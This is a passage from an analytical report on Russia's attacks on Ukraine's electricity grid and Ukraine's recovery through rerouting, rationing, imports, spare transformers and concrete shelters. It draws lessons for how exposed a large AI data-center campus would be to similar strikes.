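The average number of weapons launched per site depends on which sites are counted. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia attacks up to 70 large energy facilities in autumn and winter* (2023), Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said that Russia attacked about 70 large energy facilities in the first winter, as well as hundreds or thousands of smaller ones. Dividing Ukrenergo's 1,200 weapons by his 70 facilities gives about 17 each, while dividing them by the Prosecutor General's 112 gives about 11. Both averages mix power plants with substations,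 and neither shows how many weapons it took to disable any one site.

The number of weapons aimed at the grid is just as uncertain, because a single salvo may be aimed at power plants, factories, ports and military sites, and Russia does not publish its target lists. Russia also launches decoy drones to distract air defense and use up its ammunition. Decoys made up about 40% of the drones in October 2025, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*. Counting them makes each hit seem to take more weapons and makes air defense look more effective. For the large raids deep into Ukraine where 5% of all drones hit their targets, the Institute for Science and International Security calculated a hit rate of 8% without the decoys.

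Repeat strikes would also make the ratio hard to interpret. Russia may have hit a site twice because the first strike did too little damage, because crews had since repaired the site, or because it did not know the first strike had worked. The ratio would not distinguish between these cases, or between an unprotected site and one behind concrete shelters, which may take many more hits to damage.

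Ukraine also keeps much of the damage secret. Welsch explains that detailed reports could help Russian military planners, so his series focuses on patterns of attack instead of assessing damage. The Air Force's "locations" don't measure damage either, since a location could be a destroyed transformer or a crater in a field.

Nearly all the launch and interception figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to overstate its interception rates to reassure the public and to understate them to strengthen its case for more Patriots. There is no clear evidence that it distorts the totals much. Welsch reports that his counts over two years differ by only 1.6% from those of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But both rely on Ukrainian Air Force reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reports are right. Counts can differ much more for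 single months and weapon types. For October 2025, Re: Russia cites one count of 108 ballistic missiles and another, from CSIS, of 148.

### What cheap drones changed

In the first winter Russia relied mainly on cruise missiles, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases ballistic missile and Shahed drone attacks on Ukraine's energy* (2026). These were too scarce and expensive to use on a transformer serving one town. Once Russia could launch well over a hundred drones a day, small substations became worth attacking. The military analyst Konrad Muzyka, whom Welsch cites, argues that hitting smaller sites near the border also forced Ukraine to move repair crews and air defense away from more important targets deeper in the country. If so, the attacks helped Russia more than the few megawatts lost at each site suggest. It is hard to tell whether Russia planned that effect.

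Cheap drones also made it affordable to strike the same places repeatedly. In March 2023 OSW judged that Russia's attacks had become too infrequent to do permanent damage, since Ukraine could stabilize the system after each one. Three years later Welsch gave the short intervals between attacks as one of the main reasons for the outages. After the attack of 20 November 2026, Ukraine's first deputy energy minister said that repeated strikes on repaired facilities were slowing recovery, according to the Kyiv Independent.

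CSIS's *Drone Saturation* argues that it hardly matters whether any one Shahed drone hits its target, because the cumulative effect matters more. This persuasively explains how Russia wears down air defense and repair crews, but it goes too far when applied to the damage, since missiles still delivered most of the explosive that got through in July 2026. Russia's worst attacks on the power system have usually combined drones and missiles.

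### The cost of drones and interceptors

A Patriot interceptor costs so much more than a Shahed drone that defense can look hopeless, but the drone's price is uncertain. Khakova and her co-authors at the Modern War Institute put a Shahed at about $20,000 and a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at around $4 million, a ratio of 200 to one. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses $35,000 for the drone. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia paid more than $370,000 each for its first Iranian drones in 2022 and had cut the cost to about $70,000 by making them itself. At $70,000 the ratio is 57 to one. The Kyiv Independent says the cost of an attack also depends on when Russia acquired the drones, how its units modified them and how many were decoys. Phenomenal World (2026) questions the whole comparison because articles repeat price estimates that have very little evidence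 behind them.

A low price per drone also understates the cost of a hit. If one $35,000 drone in ten gets through, Russia spends $350,000 for each one that does, and more per hit because some of those miss. Even then, a hit may be cheap compared with a large transformer, which costs millions of dollars.

A more serious weakness is that Ukraine tries not to use Patriots against drones. It relies instead on guns, jamming, aircraft and interceptor drones. CSIS found that these helped keep the balance of costs in Ukraine's favor, though Ukraine still used up expensive Western interceptors. Khakova and her co-authors acknowledge that Patriots are poorly suited to mass drone attacks and that interceptor drones have narrowed the gap.

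The number of interceptors limits defense against ballistic missiles. According to the Modern War Institute article, Russia can make 120 ballistic missiles a month, or 1,440 a year, while American factories make about 600 of the latest PAC-3 interceptors a year for all their customers. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) projects that Russia could fire up to 840 ballistic missiles in 2026. If Ukraine intercepted 10.2% of them, 754 would get through.

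Cost ratios also leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. A government guarding an AI campus with billions of dollars' worth of computers would spend $4 million to stop one missile, and probably to stop one drone, as long as it had interceptors left. For a single valuable site, the number of interceptors in stock is therefore a better measure of how well it can be defended than the cost ratio.

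### A defended site far from the attacker

Russia launches ballistic missiles from regions near the border and drones from both Russia and occupied Ukrainian territory. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that damage has become concentrated partly in frontline and southern regions. A Shahed drone can fly about 2,000 kilometers, enough to cross Ukraine but far short of the distance between China and the United States. A state attacking a campus on another continent would have to bring its forces closer or use scarcer, more expensive long-range weapons. Russia can strike the same places repeatedly because its attacks are cheap, and either option would remove much of that advantage.

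A campus would also be a smaller area to defend. Khakova and her co-authors consider it impossible to protect every important part of a grid with a Patriot battery, but a government could concentrate its defenses around one campus and the equipment that supplies it. An attacker can also concentrate its weapons, however, and Ihnat told RBC-Ukraine that Russia now sends large numbers of them at a single city or region at once, which makes them harder to stop. Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf got through despite the air defenses of American allies.

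Ukraine's leakage rates should not be applied to an AI data center, because they changed a lot even with the same two countries fighting. The share of Russian ballistic missiles that got through rose from about 60% in January 2026 to over 90% in October. A defender with plenty of interceptors would probably do better than Ukraine did in October, and an attacker with more advanced missiles might do better than Russia. The more general finding, that a determined attacker with enough weapons gets some through, is much more likely to hold.

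An attacker who wanted to keep a data center campus off the grid for half a year would probably also have to keep striking as crews restored the supply, which would mean fighting a continuing war rather than carrying out one act of sabotage. OSW's *On the verge of blackout* (2023) reports that Russia's first mass attack, on 10 October 2022, used 84 missiles, nearly 40 of which hit, and destabilized the grid across half of Ukraine. A single salvo can therefore cause a large blackout even on a grid in good condition. But the long shortages of the following months took many more attacks to produce, and eased when the attacks became less frequent.

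## How Ukraine restored supply

After most attacks, Ukraine's grid operators have restored part of the lost supply within hours. They first isolate the damage and route power around it, then ration what remains and bring in electricity from abroad or from small local generators. Crews install spare or salvaged equipment where they have it, and manufacturers build replacements for the rest. The first steps take seconds to hours, but building replacements can take years. The steps overlap, and the grid has often run for months with the later ones unfinished.

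### Isolating damage and rerouting power

Isolating a damaged section of the grid is largely automatic, and protective switches do it within a fraction of a second. Operators then separate the section more carefully so that they can safely restore power around it. There seems to be no public figure for how long the operators' work takes after a strike.

Rerouting power around damaged equipment takes hours. In November 2025, a Russian attack cut off about 332,000 consumers in the Chernihiv region. Within a few hours, operators had switched nearly half of them to backup routes, leaving 173,500 without power, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025). Those remaining consumers depended on emergency repairs.

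Ukraine had many backup routes for power. Ukrainian officials cited by the Congressional Research Service say the Soviet-era grid served a much larger industrial base, so every city could receive power by several routes. Ukraine had also refurbished lines since 2017 to prepare for joining the European grid, and Ukrenergo had modeled how the system would work at different levels of destruction. The redundancy had gaps, since weak transmission limited the output of some nuclear plants even before the invasion.

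### The system failure of 23 November 2022

Ukraine's best-documented recovery followed its worst grid failure. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, and in Ukraine they produce current at 50 cycles a second. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, they all slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which cuts supply further.

On 23 November 2022, Russian strikes lowered the grid's frequency, and emergency protection disconnected every reactor at the three nuclear plants under Ukrainian control, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Power supply to ZNPP restored* (2022). Almost all thermal and hydroelectric plants also stopped, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *DTEK announces resumption of operation of its power plants, power grids*. Part of Moldova, whose grid is connected to Ukraine's, lost power too. Nearly 12 million Ukrainian customers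 had no electricity that evening, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky* (2022).

Kharchenko, the Energy Research Centre's director, considered the automatic shutdown the good part of the news because most of the plants could restart quickly. In Media Center Ukraine's *Power Engineers Returned the System to Operation in 10–11 Hours After Blackout* (2022), he said that Ukraine's grid was working as a single system again within 10 to 11 hours. To restore a grid after a blackout, operators have to start some plants without power from the grid, supply small areas around them, match the frequencies of those areas and join them together. The Congressional Research Service says the industry regards this procedure, called a black start, as one of the most complex grid operations.

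Hydroelectric and thermal plants came back before nuclear plants, according to a Ukrenergo statement relayed in Interfax's *Ukrainian power system gradually recovering after 'emergency shutdowns'* (2022). A hydroelectric plant needs little more than flowing water and a small auxiliary supply to start, while a reactor needs reliable outside power for its pumps and many hours to return to full output. Ukrenergo said recovery was taking longer than after earlier attacks because the nuclear plants had shut down.

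Ukraine's nuclear plants recovered more slowly than early reports suggested. AFP's *Ukraine nuclear plants reconnect to grid after strikes* (2022) reported that all three plants had reconnected by the morning of 24 November, but the energy ministry did not expect them to start supplying electricity until that evening.

Operators reconnected water, heating and drainage utilities before most other users. On 24 November the energy minister said critical facilities across the country had power again, according to Ukrinform. Households waited longer. The Kyiv Post reported that some districts of Kyiv had no electricity for 36 hours and that Lviv had a 30-hour blackout, during which doctors performed nine organ transplants under generator-powered lights.

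By the evening of 24 November, the system was meeting less than half of the country's electricity needs, according to OSW's *Kremlin energy blackmail. 274th day of the war* (2022). Kharchenko put the figure at about 70% the next day. Ukrenergo said that afternoon that practically every region had power again, but more than six million customers were still without it that evening. A region counted as restored once it had some electricity, so such announcements are a poor guide to how many people had power.

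Full supply did not return afterward. According to Babel, Kudrytskyi expected the nuclear plants to need one or two more days after all regions were back to reach their planned output. Ukrenergo could then replace emergency cuts with scheduled ones. Kharchenko expected consumers to have electricity for at least 16 to 18 hours a day under those schedules.

The average household lost power for a total of five weeks that autumn. A campus without power for that long would have lost about 35 campus-days, plus any work it had to redo. Most of that loss would have come from weeks of rationing, and only two or three days of it from the collapse of 23 November.

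### Who goes without

Ukraine keeps its grid working by rationing electricity, choosing which users lose power. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of rationing. Ukrenergo and local authorities agree on hourly outage schedules in advance, while dispatchers impose emergency cuts immediately if the whole system is at risk of collapse. Scheduled cuts give users time to shut equipment down properly.

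Ukraine guarantees supply to some users, including military units, the defense industry and services that communities depend on. The government sets how much power facilities on its critical list need, and requires them to have backup power in case emergency cuts still reach them. The guarantee is hard to carry out when a hospital shares a line with apartment blocks, because the operator can't cut off the apartments without cutting off the hospital. So Ukraine has developed projects to give critical facilities separate lines.

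Officials also have to choose between essential services. In the winter of 2025–26, Kyiv had to keep its subway running because it carried 71% of passengers on the city's electric transport. The city instead cut power to trams and trolleybuses and replaced some of them with diesel buses, according to DiXi Group.

Industrial users have generally done worse than protected ones. In late 2022, large companies with undamaged production lines had to cut output because they lacked electricity. DiXi Group explains that an outage can also ruin a production run, damage equipment and require a long restart. Many companies responded by moving energy-intensive work to the night, starting production lines one at a time and installing batteries or gas generators. There seems to be no public count of the hours lost by industrial and protected users, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

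Companies could also avoid the cuts by importing electricity. From October 2023, a business had to import 30–50% of its electricity, depending on the season, to qualify. Jermalavičius and colleagues report that the government raised the requirement to 80% year-round in August 2024. A one-gigawatt campus would therefore have to import 800 megawatts, about a third of the combined import limit that European operators set for Ukraine and Moldova in January 2026. That limit might leave room for one such campus, but not for several.

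Whether a government protected an AI campus from power cuts would depend on what it thought the campus was for. It might treat a commercial campus like any other factory and limit its power, as Ukraine's energy ministry did to industrial businesses in November 2026. If it considered the campus vital to national security, it could classify it with the defense industry. Keeping the campus running would then mean withholding enough electricity from other users to supply roughly a million homes.

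### Imports and local generation

Ukraine and Moldova joined the continental European grid in March 2022. The larger grid immediately helped to keep their frequency stable, but it supplied little electricity at first. Ukraine began importing small amounts only in January 2023, so commercial imports did not help with the November 2022 recovery. European operators allowed up to 700 megawatts of imports by February 2023, 2,100 by December 2024 and 2,450 in January 2026.

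In mid-January 2026, Ukraine's electricity demand exceeded what it could supply by about seven gigawatts. Even the highest import limit, 2,450 megawatts, equals only about a third of that gap. The limit is a safety calculation based on the N−1 rule, and damage inside Ukraine can lower it. Power arriving at the western border also has to travel over a limited number of lines to reach shortages in the east.

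Prices and politics can also leave import capacity unused. In July 2024, Ukrainians had outages of up to 12 hours a day while some import capacity sat idle. Jermalavičius and colleagues attribute the idle capacity partly to price caps in Ukraine, which made foreign electricity unattractive to buyers, and partly to restrictions by neighboring countries. The connection can also fail when Ukraine most needs it, as when Ukraine and Moldova separated from the European grid during the system failure of 31 January 2026.

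Small generators fill some of the remaining gap. The regional figures in DiXi Group's map of distributed generation in February 2026 add up to about 1.4 gigawatts, which would supply many hospitals and water pumps but only one or two large AI campuses. An emergency diesel generator already on site can start within about a minute, but there seems to be no public average for how long Ukraine takes to install a new gas-fired unit.

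Kyiv's district heating system had 136 backup generators, 15 units producing both heat and power, and 69 mobile boilers before the winter of 2025–26. DiXi Group finds that these kept the system broadly working but couldn't replace the three large plants that provided 47% of the city's heating capacity. The main use of small units is to keep a few essential loads running while the operator waits for a larger source.

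### Spares and the wait for a new transformer

Ukraine has often restored supply within days, despite the two- to four-year wait for a new large transformer. In many cases the operator can bypass the damaged unit. In others, a spare is already in the country, so the delay is the time crews take to install it. Ukrenergo said it had cut installation time to three or four days, from two to three months in peacetime, according to the Congressional Research Service.

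The figure of three or four days is Ukrenergo's own and appears to cover only installation. It presumably leaves out transport, and repairs to a badly damaged site could add a lot of time. Crews under attack may also skip tests they would run in peacetime. Even if the true figure were several weeks, it would be far shorter than the wait for a new unit.

The long order time matters once the spares run out. Suppose an operator has 12 usable spares, loses three transformers a month and receives one. Its stock shrinks by two a month and runs out after six months. Until then, each replacement takes days or weeks, but afterward most replacements have to wait for a new delivery. An operator who tracked only successful repairs would have little warning of the change.

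Ukraine started with a stockpile and later received a lot of equipment from abroad. By early 2025 the Ukraine Energy Support Fund, the main channel for this aid, had provided more than €1 billion of equipment and materials, from large transformers to the smallest parts. Together they weighed more than 6,000 tonnes. A large autotransformer can weigh about 200 tonnes, so this was the weight of about 30 of them. Ukraine had needed about 60 in early 2023, although it also received equipment in other ways.

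Much of the equipment other countries could spare did not match the voltages of Ukraine's grid. Ukraine's main transmission voltages are 750 and 330 kilovolts, while most of continental Europe uses 400. A transformer changes voltage by a ratio set by its coils, so one built to turn 400 kilovolts into 110 would produce only about 91 kilovolts (110 × 330/400) from a 330-kilovolt line. Many transformers can adjust this ratio slightly, but usually not enough to make up the difference. The Baltic countries also use 330 kilovolts, so they are a more promising source of spares than most of Europe. Equipment for 110 or 220 kilovolts is easier to share because both Ukraine and continental Europe use those levels.

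Jermalavičius and colleagues credit Ukrainian engineers with adapting foreign equipment quickly, but they also describe avoidable delays. Ukraine had no established procedure for collecting energy companies' requests, and officials had to check that companies were not presenting ordinary modernization plans as emergency repairs. Some donors wanted to supply only transformers or only renewable energy equipment.

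DiXi Group argues that the speed of recovery depends more on standard equipment than on money, and that prepared kits and mobile substations can shorten the work from weeks to days. This is persuasive for substations, where crews can install a standard unit if they have one, but less so for wrecked power plants, which are mostly custom-built. Standard spares also cost money and have to be bought before an attack.

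Kudrytskyi said that workers had restored the grid to 90% to 95% of its prewar state by December 2023 (Michigan Public, 2023). Most of that work took less than a year, even though about 40 major substations had been damaged or destroyed. Few transformers ordered after the first strikes could have arrived by then, so crews must have managed with repairs, stockpiles and second-hand units in many places. Kudrytskyi had reason to sound confident in wartime, and his figure covers the grid but not power plants. The same report noted concerns that parts of the system were more vulnerable than before.

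The developer of an AI campus knows which transformers the site uses and can buy spares in advance for a small fraction of what it spends on computers. It would have to keep some of the spares elsewhere, because a single attack could destroy both the transformers in use and any spares stored next to them.

### What slows repair

Repeat strikes undo finished repairs, use up spares, damage temporary connections and leave crews less time to work between attacks. By August 2024, DTEK said its crews had restarted thermal plants from a complete stop 41 times after shelling, according to Jermalavičius and colleagues.

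Repair crews can't always start when an attack ends, because the military must first authorize emergency work, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. New air-raid alerts can interrupt repairs, and crews near the front may have only short periods to reach a site safely. There seems to be no public figure for the hours these delays add nationwide.

In an extreme case, the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant went a month without outside power in autumn 2025 and depended on emergency diesel generators until crews repaired a 750-kilovolt line, according to LB.ua (2025). By then, workers had restored the plant's power lines 42 times since the invasion. A line is usually much easier to repair than a large transformer, so fighting and poor access probably explain much of the delay.

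Workers are also at risk. A Russian attack on a DTEK thermal plant in June 2024 injured three workers, though this doesn't show that Russia was targeting repair crews. Ukraine exempts some energy workers from military service but can still call up others. Regional distribution companies lend each other crews and equipment, which works better when one region is badly hit than when attacks damage many at once.

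### Has recovery become slower?

In May 2025, Jermalavičius and colleagues wrote that Ukraine's power system had survived partly because repairs outpaced destruction. DiXi Group's estimates of available generating capacity suggest that repairs did outpace destruction over the preceding year, but not in the months that followed. The figures below are in gigawatts and exclude wind and solar power.

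| Date | Nuclear | Thermal, including combined heat and power | Hydroelectric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 18.4 |
| May 2024 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| November 2024 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 14.7 |
| May 2025 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| October 2025 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| January 2026 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Ukraine gained 2.6 gigawatts of supply even though the attacks continued. It then lost 4.8 gigawatts in eight months. Strikes on gas facilities and power plants were probably the main cause of the loss, though fuel shortages or maintenance may have contributed.

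The recovery of November 2022 is a poor guide to what happened later. Many of the plants that stopped then were undamaged and could restart, so supply rose from under half to about 70% of what the country needed within roughly a day. By January 2026, Ukraine had much less idle capacity to restart. Kyiv's electricity deficit reached 35–45% of its available winter generating capacity in January and February, according to DiXi Group, and better switching could only share out that shortage.

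Reports from November 2026 are mixed on whether recovery was slowing. The first deputy energy minister said that repeat strikes were slowing it, but DTEK reconnected a record number of households that month, partly because households lost power so often.

No public data set seems to record how long restoration took after each attack, and the attacks have changed over time. The Chernihiv case suggests that rerouting could still take only hours in late 2025, at least where undamaged routes remained. Restoring full supply probably takes longer than it used to, because Ukraine has less spare generation and its crews have less time between strikes. An AI campus on a grid in good condition would probably get power back much sooner after a first attack than after a fourth winter of attacks.

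## Concrete shelters and buried substations

Spare transformers help only after a strike, so Ukraine has also tried to protect its existing transformers. In December 2022 the government told the military and the emergency service to design standard protective structures and to list the most important substations. By summer 2023 it had defined three levels of protection, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor.

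### The three levels

First-level protection consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rock or sand), which are meant to stop fragments. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability*, Kharchenko says that fragments from an explosion 20 meters away can disable equipment, and that near misses are more common than direct hits. Vitalii Zaichenko, who now heads Ukrenergo, considers gabions largely outdated. In LB.ua's *Є підстанція-рекордсмен яка витримала понад 20 ударів дронами по своєму укриттю* (2026), he says they worked in the first years, when Russian missiles fell somewhere on a substation's grounds. Drones can hit the transformer itself, and the oil inside it catches fire at once.

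Second-level protection is a reinforced-concrete structure built around a transformer to withstand attack drones. Most of these structures at large substations are seven or eight stories high, according to *Будуємо другий рівень захисту на 120 об’єктах*, from Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service. Third-level protection is a much larger permanent structure, partly or wholly underground in some accounts, that should survive a direct hit from some types of missile.

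| Level | Meant to stop | Cost | Building time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fragments | No public unit cost | No public average | 90 facilities by September 2025 |
| Second | Attack drones | $1.5–12 million per transformer | Two years for one group of 46 | 235 transformers by October 2026 |
| Third | Direct hits by some missiles | About $106 million per substation | Unfinished after more than two years | Begun at 22 sites, none finished by October 2025 |

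The dollar figures here assume 42 hryvnias to the dollar, roughly the rate in late 2025. The third-level cost is the average contract value because no third-level structure has been finished.

Second-level prices varied widely by buyer. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to UAH 120 million ($2.9 million) to shelter one transformer. The Restoration Agency, a state body that built many of the other shelters, paid between UAH 200 million and 500 million ($5–12 million). A temporary commission of Ukraine's parliament concluded that Ukrenergo's prices were close to market levels and the agency's were three to four times higher. The agency's sites included some of the largest substations, which may explain part of the difference, but the commission's chair wanted law enforcement to examine the contracts.

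Ukraine's restoration agency needed two years to shelter 46 units at 22 substations, its head, Serhii Sukhomlyn, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Держагенство відновлення захистило 46 об’єктів "Укренерго"*. Crews have to switch equipment off while they build around it, which can leave consumers without power. Sheltering every transformer at once would have caused a blackout, so Ukrenergo split its program into two phases and started with the substations that carry power between regions, according to hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks*.

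Some delays were avoidable. Ukrenergo and the emergency service did not agree on a full list of requirements until August 2024. State auditors found that the Restoration Agency had spent less than UAH 19 billion of the almost UAH 30 billion it received for the work in 2023–24. They judged the program's management ineffective and found most of the fortifications unfinished, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine’s energy facilities is incomplete* (2025).

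Sources disagree about how large the early program was. Business Censor reports that the government assigned 22 substations to the agency and 63 substations to Ukrenergo. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* gives 22 substations and 63 autotransformers. Both outlets probably drew on the same plan, and one of them mislabeled the 63. The 63 were more likely substations, because by October 2025 the parliamentary commission counted 88 autotransformers at the sites assigned to Ukrenergo, either in shelters or waiting for crews to finish their shelters. That is more than a plan for 63 autotransformers would have covered, unless the plan had grown.

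### How much of the grid has shelters

In November 2025 Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, said that more than 70 of the company's 160–180 large transformers, about two fifths, had concrete shelters. A month earlier, Ukrenergo had said that more than half of its "facilities" had them. The statements may both be true, since Ukrenergo could have been counting sites or capacity rather than transformers.

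Kudrytskyi argued that sheltering two fifths of Ukrenergo's transformers was nearly enough, since Ukraine could lose all the others and still cover all or nearly all of its winter consumption. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025), he said the grid was built when Ukraine used about 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, while it now uses less than 100 billion. He put the transformers' total capacity at two to three times consumption. The arithmetic supports his claim. If 41% of the transformers have shelters and total capacity is 2.5 times consumption, the sheltered ones can carry about 103% of consumption (0.41 × 2.5). If total capacity is only twice consumption, they can carry 82%.

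But a national total doesn't show where the sheltered capacity is, and a surplus in one region doesn't help another if the lines between them are down. Zaichenko's later claim is more useful because it covers individual regions. In April 2026 he said that almost every region had enough sheltered capacity to carry power from plants and from Europe to the local networks. Both men were talking only about transformers, though, and the long outages of the winter between their statements had other causes as well, including the shortage of generation.

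Protection expanded quickly in 2026. By early October crews had finished protective work at nearly 120 of 170 Ukrenergo sites, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*. The 170 sites are probably transformers or individual structures, not substations as the headline says, because Ukrenergo has only about 100 key substations. On 30 October Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that 235 transformers had second-level protection, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Ukrenergo owns fewer large transformers than that, so his total must include other companies' equipment.

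### Do the shelters work?

The best-known figure for the protection's effectiveness is Kharchenko's 98%. He said that, as of 15 October 2025, Russia had destroyed one autotransformer among 74 protected facilities, with a direct hit by a heavy missile, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025).

The 98% is the share of protected sites that had not lost their transformer, not the chance that a shelter survives a hit. The 74 sites presumably include newly finished shelters and others that Russia never struck. If Russia had hit 20 of them, a single loss would mean that 95% of the shelters hit had survived. The number actually hit is not public, though Sukhomlyn said that shelters had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations.

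Officials also cite shelters that survived many hits. Kharchenko described a site that took 13 hits in one attack and kept working. Shmyhal said in January 2026 that some shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. In April, Zaichenko spoke of a "record-holder" substation that had taken more than 20. Shmyhal and Zaichenko may well have been describing the same site.

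These cases are better evidence of how well the concrete works than the 98% figure is. Suppose each drone hit had a 10% chance of destroying the transformer inside, regardless of earlier hits. The chance of surviving 20 hits would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the risk per hit were 2%, it would be 67%. Surviving 20 hits is therefore some evidence that the risk per hit is low, but weaker evidence than it looks. Officials tend to talk about the shelter that survived the most hits, and some shelter would probably survive many even if the risk per hit were fairly high. Estimating the risk properly would require the total numbers of hits and losses, which Ukraine has not published.

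Everyone quoted so far has ties to the shelter program. Shmyhal is responsible for it, Zaichenko and Sukhomlyn run the organizations that build the shelters, and Kharchenko is an outside expert who relies on their data. The parliamentary commission is the closest to an independent check. An opposition politician chairs it, and it accused the Restoration Agency of overpaying. It found only one case of a missile penetrating a finished second-level shelter and destroying the transformer. But its counts of transformers in finished and nearly finished shelters add up to exactly 74, so it and Kharchenko probably used the same data. The state auditors examined spending and construction progress, and there seems to be no independent survey of how well the shelters have withstood attacks.

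The commission reported that in the second half of 2024 Ukraine lost several transformers at sites where crews had not finished the second-level shelters. The loss of one transformer at finished sites, compared with several at unfinished ones, is consistent with the shelters working, though Russia may not have attacked the two groups equally.

It also contradicts Sukhomlyn, who said in January 2026 that Russia had destroyed no transformer in a shelter built by his agency. The commission lists 25 connected transformers in the agency's shelters and notes that one was later destroyed. Радіо Свобода paraphrases Sukhomlyn as saying that none was "fully" destroyed, so he may not have counted a transformer that was damaged beyond use; if that isn't the explanation, either he or the commission is wrong.

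There is less evidence on losses in 2026. At the end of October Shmyhal said that a ballistic missile had hit a sheltered object only once in six months of intense attacks. He presented this as proof that the shelters work, but concrete doesn't affect whether a missile hits, so the low number mostly reflects where Russia aimed and how accurate its missiles were. He did not say whether the transformer survived. The six months he cited exclude the winter of 2025–26, when outages were worst.

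Ukrenergo was more cautious two weeks later, saying that its shelters reduce the scale of the damage but cannot fully preserve the equipment, LB.ua reported. The regional grid company in Zaporizhzhia is more positive. It estimates that shelters and anti-drone nets keep more than two thirds of Russian strikes from doing serious damage, and that mass outages after strikes on its sites have fallen by over 70% in a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine. These are the company's own figures, and better switching or fewer large attacks could also have reduced the outages.

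On balance, second-level shelters very probably protect transformers well against drones. How well they do against missiles is mostly unknown.

### What the shelters leave exposed

Second-level shelters were not designed for heavy missiles. Sukhomlyn has said plainly that protection calculated for Shahed drones would not withstand ballistic missiles.

The concrete shelters also cover very little of a substation. Ukrenergo's sites span 20 to 70 hectares each, so the company concentrated on autotransformers, the hardest equipment to replace. Yaroslav Ponomarenko, who monitors military threats for Ukrenergo, told Novyny.LIVE in November 2026 that most of the equipment that crews could technically shelter was now protected, but that some parts of a substation can't be enclosed in concrete. Ukrenergo has begun sheltering some other important equipment, which it calls "second level plus". A transformer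 can therefore survive an attack undamaged but deliver no power until crews repair the equipment around it.

Power plants are even harder to shelter. Sukhomlyn estimated that enclosing one large thermal plant would require a structure like the one over the ruined Chornobyl reactor, which would take about five years to build and cost tens of billions of hryvnias. Generating companies protect selected equipment instead. An AI campus's own power plant would also be much harder to shelter than a grid connection.

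Regional networks were late to protect their substations. In October 2025 Kharchenko said that many of these substations did not even have gabions. He blamed Ukraine's funding rules, under which a regional company can spend only what the regulator allows it to collect from customers. The regulator had allowed nothing for shelters, and he said a director who built one anyway would go to prison. The companies also had few spare transformers, although theirs are smaller and easier to replace than Ukrenergo's.

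The government funded the work itself that autumn, setting aside UAH 5.2 billion for more than 100 regional sites and UAH 800 million for 15 railway substations. Most of the regional contracts were for UAH 60–63 million ($1.5 million). Construction began in mid-November, with crews working two or three shifts, and the agency aimed to finish 120 sites by March 2026. In January the sites were between 30% and 80% complete, and a drone had just flown into one of the half-built shelters. Sukhomlyn said the country has thousands of such transformers and could not protect them all even in two years.

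Progress since then has been uneven. By September 2026, over 90% of the key sites in the Zaporizhzhia network had second-level protection, its operator said. The Kyiv regional administration had chosen 26 priority substations, but the work was only 55% complete by mid-November, according to 24 Канал's *Готово лише на 55%* (2026). The administration handed the sites to the Restoration Agency to finish and audit. None of the 26 shelters was ready, and the magazine Focus asked what had happened to the program's UAH 1.8 billion.

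### How Russia responded

Sukhomlyn told reporters in January 2026 that the agency had almost finished its work at the large substations and that Russia had been attacking smaller ones since September 2025, according to Delo.ua. Given the timing, the shelters were probably one reason for the change, because they made the large transformers harder to destroy. But Russia also had far more drones by then, and it would probably have started attacking small substations anyway once it had enough of them.

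Russia kept attacking large substations but changed what it tried to damage there. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, said in late November 2026 that Russia had moved from precise strikes on the main equipment to spreading damage over wide areas of exposed equipment, because the autotransformers were fairly well protected. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said crews can fix much of the damage from a single attack in two or three hours, but the wider damage takes far longer.

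Russia also used more of the weapons that the shelters were not built to stop. On 14 October 2026 it fired 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones at Kyiv, the surrounding region and Kharkiv. Ukrenergo's substations lost a significant amount of equipment, and at least 600,000 customers lost power, according to UA.News' *The October 14 attack on energy sector was one of most massive* (2026). Ivan Fedorov, the governor of the Zaporizhzhia region, had told Радіо Свобода that above-ground shelters can stop a Shahed, so an enemy who sees that drones aren't working will turn to heavier weapons. The shelters are probably not the only reason for the shift. Ukraine was also running short of interceptors for ballistic missiles, which made the missiles more attractive to Russia against any target.

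The shelters have still helped. Without them, Russia could have used cheap drones to destroy transformers that take years to replace. Instead, it has to use scarcer missiles or settle for damage that crews can repair sooner. Sukhomlyn says that without the shelters Ukraine could no longer have moved power from west to east and would have had no electricity at all. That is probably an exaggeration, given the grid's spare capacity and Ukrenergo's stock of replacements.

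### Third-level structures and going underground

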